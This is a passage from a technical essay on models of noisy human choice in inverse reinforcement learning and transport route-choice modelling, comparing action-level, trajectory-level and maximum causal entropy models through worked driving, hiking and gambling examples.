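|---|---|---|---|
| Action-level | 26.9% | 9.1% | 73.1% |
| Trajectory-level | 4.4% | 12.0% | 95.6% |

A learner using action-level noise predicts that drivers will take the slower bypass three times as often as any one of the faster routes. If drivers use all nine routes equally often, the learner will have to infer that something about the old town appeals to them.

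Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020) chose the trajectory-level model for this reason in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, where they taught a simulated robot two ways of sorting onions. Their method learned the rewards more accurately than an earlier one that grouped demonstrations using a softmax over action values. But it also changed how the grouping worked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label bias.

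Whether "bias" is the right word depends on how people choose. Someone who chooses between the left and right roads at A, and only later notices the fork, really will take road 3 half the time.

### Many similar routes

The old town also illustrates the opposite complaint, that trajectory-level noise gives too much weight to groups of similar routes. Drivers in this model almost never take the bypass, though it is only a minute slower, because there are eight ways through the town. If those eight routes differ by a few side streets, most drivers would probably regard them as one or two options. This is an instance of Debreu's problem with close copies of an option.

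Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this with an online experiment in which participants chose among paths drawn on a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group could pass the obstacle on the left or the right by equally long paths, or take a path straight through it, drawn to catch people who hadn't read the instructions. In this group, 47.5% went left. A second group saw the same paths and two more on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the original right-hand path. If the softmax applies to paths, the share going left should have fallen to 23%, but it was 41%.

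The difference from the prediction was statistically significant, even though the second group had only 37 people. So the extra paths did not draw people to the right nearly as much as the softmax predicts. But these participants picked from a handful of finished drawings, which is a more direct choice among trajectories than people make while walking or driving.

Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each trajectory's weight by a measure of how many similar trajectories there are. They compare trajectories by their features, so routes with identical features share the weight of a single route. Their model predicted that 47.5% would still go left, which the data didn't rule out. Action-level noise would give the same figure if people first picked a side and then a path, so the experiment doesn't distinguish it from their correction.

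With the correction, a route's weight depends on all the other routes, so the backward pass no longer works without changes. Bobu and colleagues instead compute the probabilities from a finite sample of trajectories. The analyst also has to decide how similar two routes must be before they count as one.

### Noise as unobserved utility

Transport researchers arrived at the same equations while trying to predict drivers' routes with McFadden's logit model. They couldn't list all the routes in a city or find out which ones a driver had considered. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2019) traces the method of avoiding this list to a traffic model that Robert Dial published in 1971. The modern version, *recursive logit*, treats a route as a series of choices between outgoing roads. It is a special case of what economists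 call *dynamic discrete choice*.

As in McFadden's account of a single choice, the driver makes no mistakes, and the randomness is a part of each road's utility that only she can see. Zimmermann and Frejinger describe a driver who learns the random parts for the outgoing roads when she reaches a junction, but knows only the averages for roads farther on. She takes the best road given what she knows. With independent Gumbel draws, her choices again follow a softmax, and the expected utility of the best option, before she sees the random parts, is a log-sum-exp.

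That explains why a soft value can exceed the value of the best road. The church is worth −5.87 rather than −6 because the driver will turn off through the market only on mornings when it suits her. Kang gives a formula for the average of the hidden, random part of an option's value on the occasions when a person chooses that option. When she takes the market road, this part averages 2.13 minutes, so the road's total value is −8 + 2.13 = −5.87. When she goes straight on, it averages 0.13 minutes and the total is again −5.87, so the turn that looked like a 2-minute mistake leaves her no worse off on average.

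Kang proves that the two traditions' models share the same action values, policy and distribution over trajectories if the random parts have mean zero and a spread that matches the entropy bonus. Recorded states and actions therefore can't distinguish the two models, however many there are. *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks* (Mai and Jaillet, 2020) proves a similar equivalence between an entropy bonus and random rewards. These results also cover random transitions, where the counterpart is the maximum causal entropy model rather than the trajectory formula.

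Conversely, *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) extends a theorem of McFadden's to show that, under standard conditions, if a person maximizes reward plus independent random terms and her choices follow a softmax, the terms must have a Gumbel distribution.

The two fields compute the weights Z(s) differently. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) notes that maximum entropy methods repeat the backward pass step by step, while recursive logit solves a system of linear equations. Both methods work because each state's weight is a weighted sum of its neighbors' weights.

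The assumption that the random parts are independent is as strong in this reading as in the other. It requires the driver's hidden reasons to be drawn afresh at every junction on every trip, but her liking for a bakery in the market or dislike of the bridge would persist from one morning to the next. Tran and colleagues list habitual plans and missing information among the things that break the model. They also describe extensions such as *nested* recursive logit, which lets the amount of noise vary from road to road and so allows richer patterns of substitution between routes.

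They also warn that the two readings have different consequences for interventions. Suppose a navigation system could make the driver take the 10-minute route every morning. If her departures from that route are errors, the system saves her 0.35 minutes a trip. If she departs from it for reasons the analyst can't see, the system stops her from acting on those reasons and leaves her worse off by the equivalent of 0.17 minutes a trip.

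## How errors accumulate over long tasks

The driver who turns off at the church on 12% of her trips loses little by it, because the market road still takes her to the station. Over a hundred such junctions, she would make about twelve wrong turns. Her total loss depends on whether she can correct each wrong turn at once, or whether it ends the trip or takes her into streets where she is likely to go wrong again. Action-level and trajectory-level noise predict the same total loss when each error causes a small, separate loss, but their predictions can differ greatly when it doesn't. Both have the same upper limit on how much a person can lose.

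### A ceiling on regret

The limit follows from a property of the softmax. Of all the ways to choose among n options at random, the softmax gives the largest total of expected value plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice. Someone who always takes the best option has an entropy of zero, so her total is just the best value. The softmax total is at least as large:

best value ≤ expected value + entropy / β.

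Entropy can't exceed log n, so a softmax choice loses at most (log n)/β on average.

Under action-level noise, the losses at each choice add up to the whole regret. Suppose again that the railway has closed, so the ring road always takes 13 minutes. The driver loses 3 minutes by choosing the ring road on 4.7% of mornings, or 0.14 minutes on average. She loses 2 minutes by turning off at the church on 11.4% of mornings, or 0.23 on average. The sum is 0.37, and her average trip does take 10.37 minutes instead of 10. In general, an action costs V*(s) − Q*(s, a), and the intermediate values cancel when these costs are added along a trajectory. With T actions and at most |A| options at each,

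expected regret ≤ T log|A| / β.

Regret under trajectory-level noise has the same upper bound. The modeled person gives up return only in exchange for the entropy bonus that Gleave and Toyer describe, which is at most T log|A| / β over T choices. The bound also holds for the self-aware version because, if we work backwards from the end of the task, each extra step adds at most (log|A|)/β to the regret.

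The ceiling on the average loss is loose. For a single choice between two options, the ceiling is log 2/β, or about 0.69/β, but the average loss never exceeds 0.28/β. It is highest when the wrong option is worse by 1.28/β. Larger errors add more loss each time, but the softmax makes them so rare that they add less on average. With β = 1 per minute, a wrong turn that takes 10 extra minutes lengthens the average trip by only about 0.03 seconds. Over a hundred two-way choices with the same β, the ceiling is 69 minutes, but action-level noise adds at most 28 minutes on average.

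Under trajectory-level noise, the limit on regret depends on task length because longer tasks usually have more possible trajectories. If a person picks one of K plans by softmax before she starts and then carries it out without error, her regret is at most (log K)/β, however long the task is. A commuter who considers five routes with β = 1 loses at most about 1.6 minutes, whether her drive has twenty junctions or two hundred. Trajectory-level noise is the case in which she considers every route. With T two-way junctions there are 2ᵀ routes, so the limit is (T log 2)/β. Two people with the same β can therefore have very different limits on their regret, depending on how many plans they consider.

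### When the slip rate is fixed

Regret can grow much faster when errors don't depend on what is at stake. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied machines that learn to copy an expert's actions. Such a machine trains on situations the expert reached. After a mistake, it may face situations the expert never demonstrated, where it is more likely to make another. They derived a regret bound that grows with the square of the task's length.

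To see where the square comes from, suppose a machine leaves the road with probability 0.001 at each step and can never get back. It loses 1 point at that step and at every later step. Over 100 steps it loses 4.9 points on average, and over 200 steps it loses 18.8. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss because the machine has twice as many chances to leave the road and, on average, loses points for twice as many steps once it does.

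A person with softmax noise responds differently to the same penalties, leaving the road mostly when the penalty is small. With β = 1 per point and k steps left, action-level noise gives her a probability of 1/(1 + exp(k)) of leaving the road, which is 27% at the last step but only 0.005% with ten steps to go. As the road gets longer, her expected loss levels off at about 0.7 points, or about 0.6 under trajectory-level noise.

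Some human errors seem closer to slips that occur at a fixed rate, however much is at stake. For example, a driver is as likely to sneeze before an important junction as before any other. Neither Boltzmann model includes such lapses, so a learner that observes one at an important moment will treat it as strong evidence about the driver's preferences. The quadratic bound is a worst case, however. If the machine could return to the road after each error, its loss would grow only linearly with the length of the task.

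To remedy this, Ross and Bagnell trained the learner over several rounds, gradually passing control from the expert to the learner, so that its training also included situations its own errors produced. They tested this on a kart-racing game and on Mario Bros.

### Errors that the person can correct

On the bridge route, each wrong turn adds 2 minutes and leaves the rest of the drive unchanged. Both models therefore predict the same average loss of 4.8 minutes over twenty junctions and 24 minutes over a hundred.

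Errors of this kind don't compound, but they can seem to if only perfect trips count as successes. The driver completes twenty junctions without a mistake on 8% of her trips, and a hundred on about three trips in a million, so by that measure her driving seems to get much worse with distance. Yet the share of time she loses to mistakes is the same on short and long trips.

### Errors that end the task

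An example is a hiker who crosses a narrow ridge to reach a hut. At each of T steps, she can place her foot safely or slip. If she slips, she ends up in the valley, has to give up the hut, and loses L = 4.6 hours, wherever the slip happens. Safe steps lose her no time, and β is 1 per hour. We write x = exp(−βL), which is about 0.01 here.

Under action-level noise, every safe step has a Q* of 0 and every slip has a Q* of −L. The hiker therefore places her foot safely with probability 1/(1 + x), and she crosses the whole ridge with probability

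(1 + x)⁻ᵀ.

Under trajectory-level noise, she has T + 1 trajectories to choose from. She can cross safely, which has a weight of 1, or slip at any one of the T steps, each with a weight of x. Her chance of crossing is

1 / (1 + Tx).

| Steps on the ridge | Action-level | Self-aware action-level | Trajectory-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 68% | 83% |
| 40 | 67% | 0.1% | 71% |
| 100 | 37% | practically 0 | 50% |
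| 1,000 | 0.005% | practically 0 | 9% |

On a short ridge, action-level and trajectory-level noise give nearly the same chance of crossing. As the ridge gets longer, that chance falls exponentially under action-level noise but only in inverse proportion to the length under trajectory-level noise.

Surprisingly, the self-aware hiker takes less care because she knows she may slip later. Reaching the next step is worth less to her, so she has less to lose by slipping now. Her carelessness at this step also makes it less worth reaching, so she takes less care at every earlier step too. On a ridge of 40 steps, this effect builds up so much that she places her first foot almost at random. A real hiker who foresaw so many slips would more likely slow down or turn back, but the hiker in this example can do neither.

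The two kinds of noise also differ in where the slips happen. On a ridge of 1,000 steps, action-level noise gives the hiker a 1% chance of slipping at each step she reaches, so about half of all slips come in the first 70 steps. Under trajectory-level noise, every slip has the same weight x, so slips spread evenly along the ridge. This means the hiker is most careful at the start. With k steps left, she slips with probability x/(1 + kx), which rises from 0.09% at the first step to 1% at the last.

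People may well concentrate harder at the start of a dangerous stretch, but trajectory-level noise predicts this for an odd reason. With k steps left, the soft value of being on the ridge is log(1 + kx), which is higher than the value of a perfect crossing and grows with k because there are more places left to fall. The model therefore predicts that the hiker will be more careful early on, partly because she has more ways to fall later.

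An analyst who fits β separately to ridges of different lengths could easily miss the disagreement between the two models. For the hiker to have an even chance of crossing a 100-step ridge, β must be 1.08 per hour with action-level noise and 1.00 with trajectory-level noise. For 1,000 steps, the values are 1.58 and 1.50. In both models, a modest increase in β makes up for a tenfold increase in length because the required β grows only with the logarithm of T. An analyst could test the models fairly by holding β fixed across lengths or by looking at where the slips occur.

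### The ridge or the road

Suppose the hiker can avoid the ridge by taking a safe road, which costs her 1 extra hour. The ridge has 100 steps.

Under action-level noise, the hiker compares a Q* of 0 for the ridge with −1 for the road and takes the ridge on 73% of her trips. Yet she slips on 63% of her crossings and loses 2.9 hours on average, so the road would save her almost two hours. The self-aware hiker values the ridge at about −4.6, as if she were certain to slip, and takes it on only 3% of her trips.

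She takes the ridge most often under trajectory-level noise, on 84% of her trips. The perfect crossing has a weight of 1, the hundred ways of slipping have a combined weight of about 1, and the road has a weight of exp(−1), or 0.37. Without the slips, the ridge's share would be 1/1.37, or 73%, the same as under action-level noise. The slips account for the rest of its share. If the ridge were 1,000 steps long, she would take it even more often, on 97% of her trips, and fall on 91% of her crossings.

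Adding choices that don't matter to the road has an even larger effect. Suppose the road has ten places where the hiker can walk on the left or the right without affecting her time. It then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 trajectories, each with a weight of 0.37. Under trajectory-level noise, she now takes the ridge on only 0.5% of her trips, even though nothing she cares about has changed. Under both versions of action-level noise, the added choices don't change how often she takes the ridge.

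The transport paper *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) proposes a correction that penalizes each junction in proportion to the logarithm of its number of options. At full strength, the penalty cancels the effect of the left-or-right choices, because each choice doubles the number of paths and the penalty halves the weight of each path. But it also applies on the ridge, where every step offers two options. The perfect crossing would incur the penalty a hundred times, while an early slip would incur it only once or twice. The ridge would then be worth about as much as a certain slip, and the hiker would take it on 3% of her trips, which happens to match the self-aware figure. An analyst could vary the strength of the penalty from place to place, but would then have to decide which choices the hiker counts as real ones.

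### Wandering away from the goal

On the ridge, an error ends the task. In other tasks, an error can leave a person in a place with more ways to go wrong. In a town laid out like a tree, for example, every junction has one street that leads toward the goal and two that lead away from it, each to a new junction of the same kind. The only way back from a wrong street is to retrace it. Each street has a cost c, and z = exp(−βc).

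Taking a wrong street adds 2c to the walker's total penalty, because she has to go down it and come back. Under action-level noise, she therefore takes the right street with probability 1/(1 + 2z²). She makes progress on average if this probability is above 1/2, which requires z below 0.707, or equivalently βc above 0.35.

Trajectory-level noise requires a sum over every path to the goal, including those with many wrong streets. Each wrong street adds two streets to the path, one out and one back, which multiplies the path's weight by z². But it multiplies the number of paths by about 8, because there are about 4 times as many ways to order the outward and returning moves and twice as many choices of street. The sum converges only if 8z² is at most 1, so z can't exceed 0.354. The penalty βc must then be at least 1.04, exactly three times the minimum under action-level noise.

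The precise solution uses a factor F, by which the total weight of all paths to the goal changes with each street of distance. To get one street closer, the walker can go directly, with weight z. Or she can take one of two wrong streets, work her way back to where she was, and then get one street closer from there:

F = z + 2zF².

The solution is F = [1 − √(1 − 8z²)] / (4z), which is a real number only if 8z² is at most 1. The walker therefore takes the right street with probability [1 + √(1 − 8z²)] / 2. As the penalty falls toward 1.04, this probability falls toward a half, and the average length of her journey grows without limit. The next table gives the average number of streets she walks to reach a goal ten streets away.

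| Penalty per street (βc) | Action-level | Self-aware action-level | Trajectory-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| 1.2 | 14 | 12 | 19 |
| 1.05 | 16 | 13 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 29 | 16 | sum diverges |
| 0.4 | 187 | 21 | sum diverges |
| 0.3 | may never arrive | 25 | sum diverges |

Expecting to make mistakes later helps the walker, because she has more reason to avoid a wrong street if she thinks she will wander on the way back. The same expectation was disastrous for the hiker on the ridge, who had less reason to avoid slipping now if a later slip was likely anyway.

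Trajectory-level noise is also sensitive to step length. With 1-meter steps, the walker in the corridor covers 15 meters under action-level noise and 23 under trajectory-level noise. If the analyst halves the step length, the penalty per step falls from 0.8 to 0.4. This is below log 2, the minimum for a corridor, so the trajectory-level model no longer gives any probabilities.

### When the path sum diverges on real maps

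Real road networks are finite, but their loops can make the path sum diverge too. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) used the trajectory-level model, among others, to learn drivers' preferences. This divergence sometimes kept the model's backward pass from converging and made its loss jump sharply, mostly when the inferred rewards came close to zero.

They explain the failures with a matrix that has a row and a column for every road segment except the destination. Each entry is exp(βr) if one segment leads to the other, where r is the reward for the move, and zero if it doesn't. Raising the matrix to the power k gives the total weight of all paths with k moves. The sum of these weights over all path lengths is finite if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1. The main text reverses this condition, placing the failures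 where the eigenvalue drops below 1, but the proof in the appendix makes the correct direction clear. The eigenvalue is above 1 when, with each extra move, the number of paths grows faster than their weights shrink.

A rough calculation shows how strict the condition is. The drives in the Google data lasted 13.3 minutes and covered 99.5 road segments on average, so one segment took about 8 seconds. If every segment led to two others and drivers cared only about time, the eigenvalue would be 2 exp(−βc) with c = 0.134 minutes. It would be below 1 only if β were above 5.2 per minute. At that value, any particular route that takes 2 minutes longer than another is about 32,000 times less likely. This model couldn't describe the driver with β = 1 per minute, even though her lapses at the church seem ordinary. Many real segments lead to only one other, and drivers also dislike turns and bad roads,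 so the true minimum for β is probably lower.

Near the limit, the model works but takes longer to compute. The Google researchers show that each round of the backward pass multiplies the error by the ratio of the second-largest eigenvalue to the largest, with the destination now included. If that ratio is 0.99, more than a third of the error can remain after 100 rounds.

Action-level noise avoids the problem because it needs only the best path from each segment, which a shortest-path search can find without summing over all paths. It requires that no loop earn a positive total reward, or the best path would never end. The Google team ruled this out by allowing only rewards of zero or less. They also built a hybrid that counts all continuations for a fixed number of steps and only the best one after that, which can't diverge either. They controlled the trajectory-level model's failures with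 careful starting values, learning rates and stopping rules.

Divergence is mostly a problem when searching for a reward. Ziebart and colleagues point out that if every observed trip reaches its destination in a finite number of steps, the weights that best fit the trips must give a finite sum. But a learner has to try other weights during the search, and the sum may diverge for some of them. The Google researchers prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights that give a finite sum form a convex set. A straight line between two points in this set therefore stays inside it, but a search that takes large steps can leave it. Ziebart and colleagues limited the risk by comparing the taxi routes only with a smaller class of reasonably good paths, which also excluded most loops.

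Recursive logit has the same difficulty, since it uses the same equations. Oyama (2022, *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*) notes that researchers have tried to avoid this difficulty by including only route features that travelers dislike, such as distance, and by adding a large penalty for U-turns. Neither measure guarantees a finite sum. Leaving out features that travelers like also makes it hard to study walkers, who may go out of their way for a pleasant street.

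Oyama used simulated trips on a map of Sioux Falls to test how often the search fails. The simulated travelers disliked long roads but liked roads with more capacity. In ten samples of 2,400 trips each, the standard method never found their preferences, even though the sum was finite at the true values. With all the trips combined, the method succeeded from one of three starting points, but from the other two it reached values for which the sum diverged.

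He also fitted the model to GPS records of people walking around Kannai Station in Yokohama. The fitting worked when the walkers' preferences included only distance and crosswalks. When he added greenery along the street, the search for parameter values failed from every set of initial values he tried.

Oyama caps the number of steps in a trip, which makes the number of paths finite. For Yokohama, he set the cap for each destination at a third more than the smallest possible number of steps, or at the longest observed trip if that was longer. With the cap, the search succeeded in every case, and the walkers turned out to like green streets. The cap also changes the predicted behavior, because the value of a place now depends on how many steps remain. A walker with few steps left heads more directly for the destination. In Oyama's tests, the capped model predicted the walkers' routes better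 than the standard model, which suggests that the standard model gives too much probability to long detours and loops.

Other researchers have changed which paths the model allows or how its preferences are estimated. The standard model gives some probability to every path, even one that misses the traveler's deadline or runs down her car's battery. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (Tran, Mai and Hoang, 2025) excludes such paths by including in the traveler's state how much time or charge she has used, and reports more stable estimates on networks with loops. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (Tran, Mai and Ha, 2025) keeps every path but treats the soft values as unknowns alongside the preferences. A solver finds both together, with the soft-value equations as constraints, so it never has to compute the sum over paths for weights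 that make it infinite. The model still cannot represent a person whose penalties are too small for her noise.

### Which tasks make errors compound

One formula connects these cases. Under trajectory-level noise, the probability of the best trajectory is

1 / Σ exp(−β × regret),

where the sum runs over all trajectories, including the best one itself. For the junctions the sum is (1 + exp(−2))ᵀ, which grows exponentially. For the ridge it is 1 + Tx, which grows steadily. In the branching town it can be infinite. The number and cost of the other trajectories therefore determine how fast success declines, wherever along the way they branch off.

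Under action-level noise, it matters a great deal where alternative paths branch off. In the 100-step ridge example, the hiker could have one way to slip at each step and then a choice of ten equally long ways down to the valley, or she could have ten ways to slip at each step, each with a single way down.

| Ridge of 100 steps | Chance of crossing, action-level | Chance of crossing, trajectory-level |
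|---|---|---|
| One way to slip, one way down | 37% | 50% |
| One way to slip, ten ways down | 37% | 9% |
| Ten ways to slip, one way down from each | 0.007% | 9% |

Under action-level noise, extra ways down make no difference, because the hiker considers only the best of them when she places her foot. Under trajectory-level noise, they add as much risk as extra ways to slip. So neither model always predicts fewer errors on long tasks. Errors compound under action-level noise when a person faces many wrong actions at each step and the reward those actions lose doesn't grow with the length of the task. They compound under trajectory-level noise when the number of trajectories containing an error grows faster than their lower reward reduces their weight, even if all the branching happens after the mistake.

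## Chance events and risk-seeking predictions

In the last two sections, the railway had closed and the ring road always took 13 minutes. Suppose the trains are running again, so the ring road takes 11 minutes on four mornings out of five and 21 minutes on the fifth. It still takes 13 minutes on average. Under action-level noise, the driver takes it exactly as often as before, because Q* averages over chance outcomes, but under trajectory-level noise she takes it about five times as often.

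When transitions are random, the trajectory-level model multiplies each trajectory's softmax weight by the probability of its chance events:

P(τ) ∝ P(chance events in τ) × exp(β R(τ)).

With β = 1 per minute, the two bridge routes have a combined weight of 5.15 × 10⁻⁵. The ring road's weight is 0.8 × exp(−11) for an open crossing plus 0.2 × exp(−21) for a closed one, or 1.34 × 10⁻⁵. The driver therefore takes the ring road on 20.6% of mornings, compared with 4.2% when the ring road always took 13 minutes. Nearly all of its weight comes from the fast mornings, and the slow ones do little to reduce it.

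### A log price for good luck

To find the weight of an action, we average exp(βR) over everything that chance could do after it. In units of reward, the action's score is

(1/β) log E[exp(β R)] ≈ mean of R + (β/2) × variance of R.

If the person makes more choices later, the weight also sums over those. The approximation is exact when the return has a normal distribution. Otherwise it works best when the return varies by much less than 1/β. Because the exponential curves upwards, the score is higher than the mean whenever the return is uncertain, so the model predicts that everyone is risk-seeking.

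The ring road scores −11.22, although its mean is −13. Gleave and Toyer explain the difference by moving the transition probability inside the exponential, where it becomes a "log cost". It is as if the person could choose the outcome of a chance event, with a larger penalty for less likely outcomes. With β = 1, the penalty for an open crossing is log(1/0.8) = 0.22 minutes, or about 13 seconds. It would be the same if a train could hold her up for a whole day.

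The effect is stronger when good luck is rare and valuable. Suppose someone can have 0 for certain or take a gamble that gives +10 with probability 0.1 and −2 otherwise. The gamble loses 0.8 on average. With β = 1, the average of exp(R) is 0.1 × exp(10) + 0.9 × exp(−2), or about 2,203, while the sure option has a weight of 1. The gamble's score is the log of that average, 7.70, which is roughly the prize of 10 plus the log of its probability, −2.30. Trajectory-level noise therefore predicts that she will gamble 99.95% of the time, while a softmax on the expected return predicts 31%.

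| β | Chance of gambling, trajectory-level | Chance of gambling, softmax on expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 40% |
| 1 | 99.95% | 31% |
| 2 | practically 100% | 17% |

Here, raising β moves behavior further from perfect choice, the opposite of its usual effect. An outcome with probability p carries a penalty of (1/β) log(1/p), which shrinks as β rises. As β goes to infinity, the person always picks the action with the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. The upper limit on regret from the previous section also fails, because for trajectory-level noise it holds only when outcomes are certain. With β = 1 and two options, the average loss should be at most log 2, or 0.69, but the gambler's is 0.80.

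The model also gives trajectories probabilities that no policy could produce. It assigns a probability of 99.95% to gambling and winning, although the gamble succeeds only one time in ten. Gleave and Toyer point out that if a transition has probability ε, no policy can produce a trajectory containing it with a probability above ε. An analyst can avoid this contradiction by taking only the action probabilities from the model and using the real probabilities for the outcomes. The prediction is then that the person still gambles almost every time, but loses nine gambles out of ten.

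### Small risks over many steps

The preference for risk can build up over a long task even when each step carries only a little risk. Suppose someone commits at the start to one of two jobs. One pays a steady wage. The other pays 0.3 less per step on average, and its pay at each step is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Compared with the steady job, each step of the variable job lowers the expected return by 0.3 but, with β = 1, raises the trajectory-level score by −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2.

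| Number of steps | Chance of choosing the variable job, trajectory-level | Chance of choosing it, softmax on expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 43% |
| 5 | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 98% | 0.25% |
| 50 | 99.995% | 0.00003% |

Over 20 steps the variable job pays 6 less on average and comes out ahead only about 9% of the time. The models' predictions diverge as the task gets longer because variances, like means, add up over independent steps. This depends on her committing to one job. If she could choose again at every step, trajectory-level noise would give the variable job a 55% chance each time, however long the task. The divergence also depends on β. When β is below 0.6, the variance bonus is less than 0.3 per step, and both models predict that she will usually take the steady job.

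Gleave and Toyer illustrate the danger with an example called RiskyPath, a simplified version of one in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010). A traveler can take a safe path that always reaches a goal worth 1 in two steps. She can also try a shortcut, which reaches the goal in one step half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100. The safe path always has the higher expected return, but the trajectory-level model favors the shortcut if the discount factor γ is small enough.

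If the shortcut's reward counts in full and the safe path's reward is multiplied by γ, the shortcut scores 1 − log 2 = 0.31 with β = 1, and the safe path scores γ. The model therefore makes the shortcut more likely than the safe path when γ is below 0.31. With β = 10, the coin flip lowers the shortcut's score by only 0.07, so the shortcut is more likely for any γ below 0.93. Even when the safe path is more likely, the model can predict frequent reckless choices. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, it predicts that the traveler takes the shortcut 36% of the time, although the shortcut's expected return is −49.5.

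### The approximation behind the formula

Ziebart and colleagues reached this formula in 2008 by way of another one. They imagined that chance settles everything in advance, so that a single *outcome sample* specifies where every action would lead. Once the sample is fixed, the task is deterministic and the ordinary trajectory-level softmax applies. The probability of a trajectory is then

P(τ) = Σ P(o) exp(β R(τ)) / Z(o),

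where the sum runs over the outcome samples o in which τ could happen, and Z(o) adds up the weights of all the trajectories that are possible in that sample.

The driver has two outcome samples, one with the crossing open and one with it closed. Under this formula, she takes the ring road on 24% of the mornings when the crossing is open and almost none of the mornings when it is closed, or 19.6% of mornings overall. She behaves as if she knew before leaving home whether the crossing would be open.

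The sum over outcome samples is usually intractable, so Ziebart and colleagues replaced Z(o) with one constant, assuming that transition randomness has only a limited effect on behavior. The approximation changes the prediction only slightly in the driver's case, where Z(o) is about a third larger when the crossing is open, and her predicted use of the ring road rises from 19.6% to 20.6%. But for the gamble, Z(o) is about 22,000 if the gamble is going to win and 1.14 if it is going to lose. Before the approximation, the formula predicts that the person will gamble 21% of the time overall, almost always when she is going to win and 12% of the time when she is going to lose. The approximation raises the overall figure to 99.95%.

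The first formula treats people as if they could foresee chance events, and the approximation adds a strong preference for long shots. The 2008 tests on taxi drivers couldn't reveal either problem, because Ziebart and colleagues modeled Pittsburgh's roads as deterministic.

### Averaging over chance

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed both problems. Their *maximum causal entropy model* uses the same formulas for the soft value V(s) and the choice probabilities as the step-by-step version of trajectory-level noise. It changes only the score of an action, which becomes

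Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)].

Without discounting, the trajectory-level model assigns an action the value r(s, a) + (1/β) log E[exp(β V(s′))], which applies a soft maximum to chance outcomes as well as to the person's own choices. The maximum causal entropy model applies the soft maximum only to the person's choices and takes an ordinary average over chance outcomes. The two models are the same when every action has only one possible outcome.

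The person still maximizes her expected return plus the entropy bonus for her own choices. But she can choose her action, not the state that follows, so the value of an action is its reward plus the average of V over the possible next states.

It matters here which entropy we count. The entropy of a whole trajectory, given its starting state, splits into two parts:

H(states, actions) = Σ H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + Σ H(aₜ | sₜ).

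The first sum comes from the environment and the second from the person. If we maximized expected return plus the total entropy, the driver would get a bonus for taking the ring road simply because the trains are unpredictable. With β = 1, the bonus would be 0.50 minutes. Gleave and Toyer therefore recommend using only the second sum, the *causal entropy*, when transitions are random.

Another way to remove the environment's part would be to measure the entropy of the actions given the states. But ordinary conditional entropy conditions each action on the whole record, including states that came later. If we know that a train held the driver up, we know that she took the ring road, so her turn at home no longer looks uncertain. *Causal conditioning* uses only what had happened by the time of the choice:

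Π P(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

Ziebart and colleagues maximize the entropy of this distribution while matching the observed feature totals and keeping the transition probabilities fixed. The guarantee about worst-case log loss then also holds for a predictor who sees each state only as it happens. They note that a learner loses this guarantee if it maximizes the joint or conditional entropy and then averages over the future.

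The repaired model gives sensible answers to all the examples so far, with β = 1 throughout:

| Risky option | Trajectory-level | Maximum causal entropy | Action-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road with trains | 20.6% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Gamble for +10 | 99.95% | 31% | 31% |
| Variable job, 20 steps | 98% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| RiskyPath shortcut, γ = 0.9 | 36% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The driver's use of the ring road returns to what it was when the drive always took 13 minutes. This use differs slightly from the action-level figure because the bridge still gets a bonus for having two roads beyond the church. Averaging over chance does not remove that bonus, so the model remains biased toward districts with many junctions.

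Ziebart and colleagues compared the two treatments of chance in a simulated chase. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, each with a fixed probability between 20% and 100% that its moves would succeed. Each agent liked or disliked sharing a square with each of the others. Both models trained on five 40-step sequences and then predicted the moves in another. The maximum causal entropy model predicted the moves consistently better than the model with the log cost across six versions of the game. The agents were programs that followed optimal policies and varied only in how far ahead they looked. The comparison shows that the log cost hurts predictions of actors who average over chance, but it doesn't show whether people do.

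### Planning as inference

The same problem appears in *control as inference*, which treats planning as a calculation with Bayes' rule. In a 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Sergey Levine gives every step a yes-or-no variable for whether the step was "optimal". It is yes with probability exp(r), where r is the step's reward, so rewards must be zero or less. Conditioning on a yes at every step makes each trajectory's probability proportional to the probability of its chance events times the exponential of its return. This is the trajectory-level model with β = 1.

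The derivation helps explain the optimism. If a friend tells us that the driver had a quick trip, we should infer that she probably chose a good road and that no train held her up. Both inferences are sound for a trip that has already happened. But a driver who is still at home can't use the second one to choose a road, because her choice doesn't affect the trains. Conditioning on "optimality" nevertheless lowers the predicted chance that she finds the crossing closed from one in five to about one in 88,000.

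Levine's remedy is to look for the distribution closest to this posterior among those that keep the real transition probabilities. He measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the difference between two distributions' log probabilities. If q has the real transitions and a policy π, the transition probabilities cancel. With β written out, the divergence from q to the posterior is

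E[Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) − β R] + log Z.

Minimizing this is the same as maximizing the causal entropy plus β times the expected return, so the solution is again the maximum causal entropy model.

### A rigorous case for the original model

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) defend the 2008 formula in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They agree that its original derivation was heuristic and replace it with a rigorous one. Their reference distribution q(τ) is the product of the starting probability and the transition probabilities, so it reflects chance alone and treats all actions alike. They prove that the 2008 formula is the distribution p that minimizes the divergence from p to q while matching the observed feature totals. The formula therefore agrees with the real transition probabilities as closely as the data allow.

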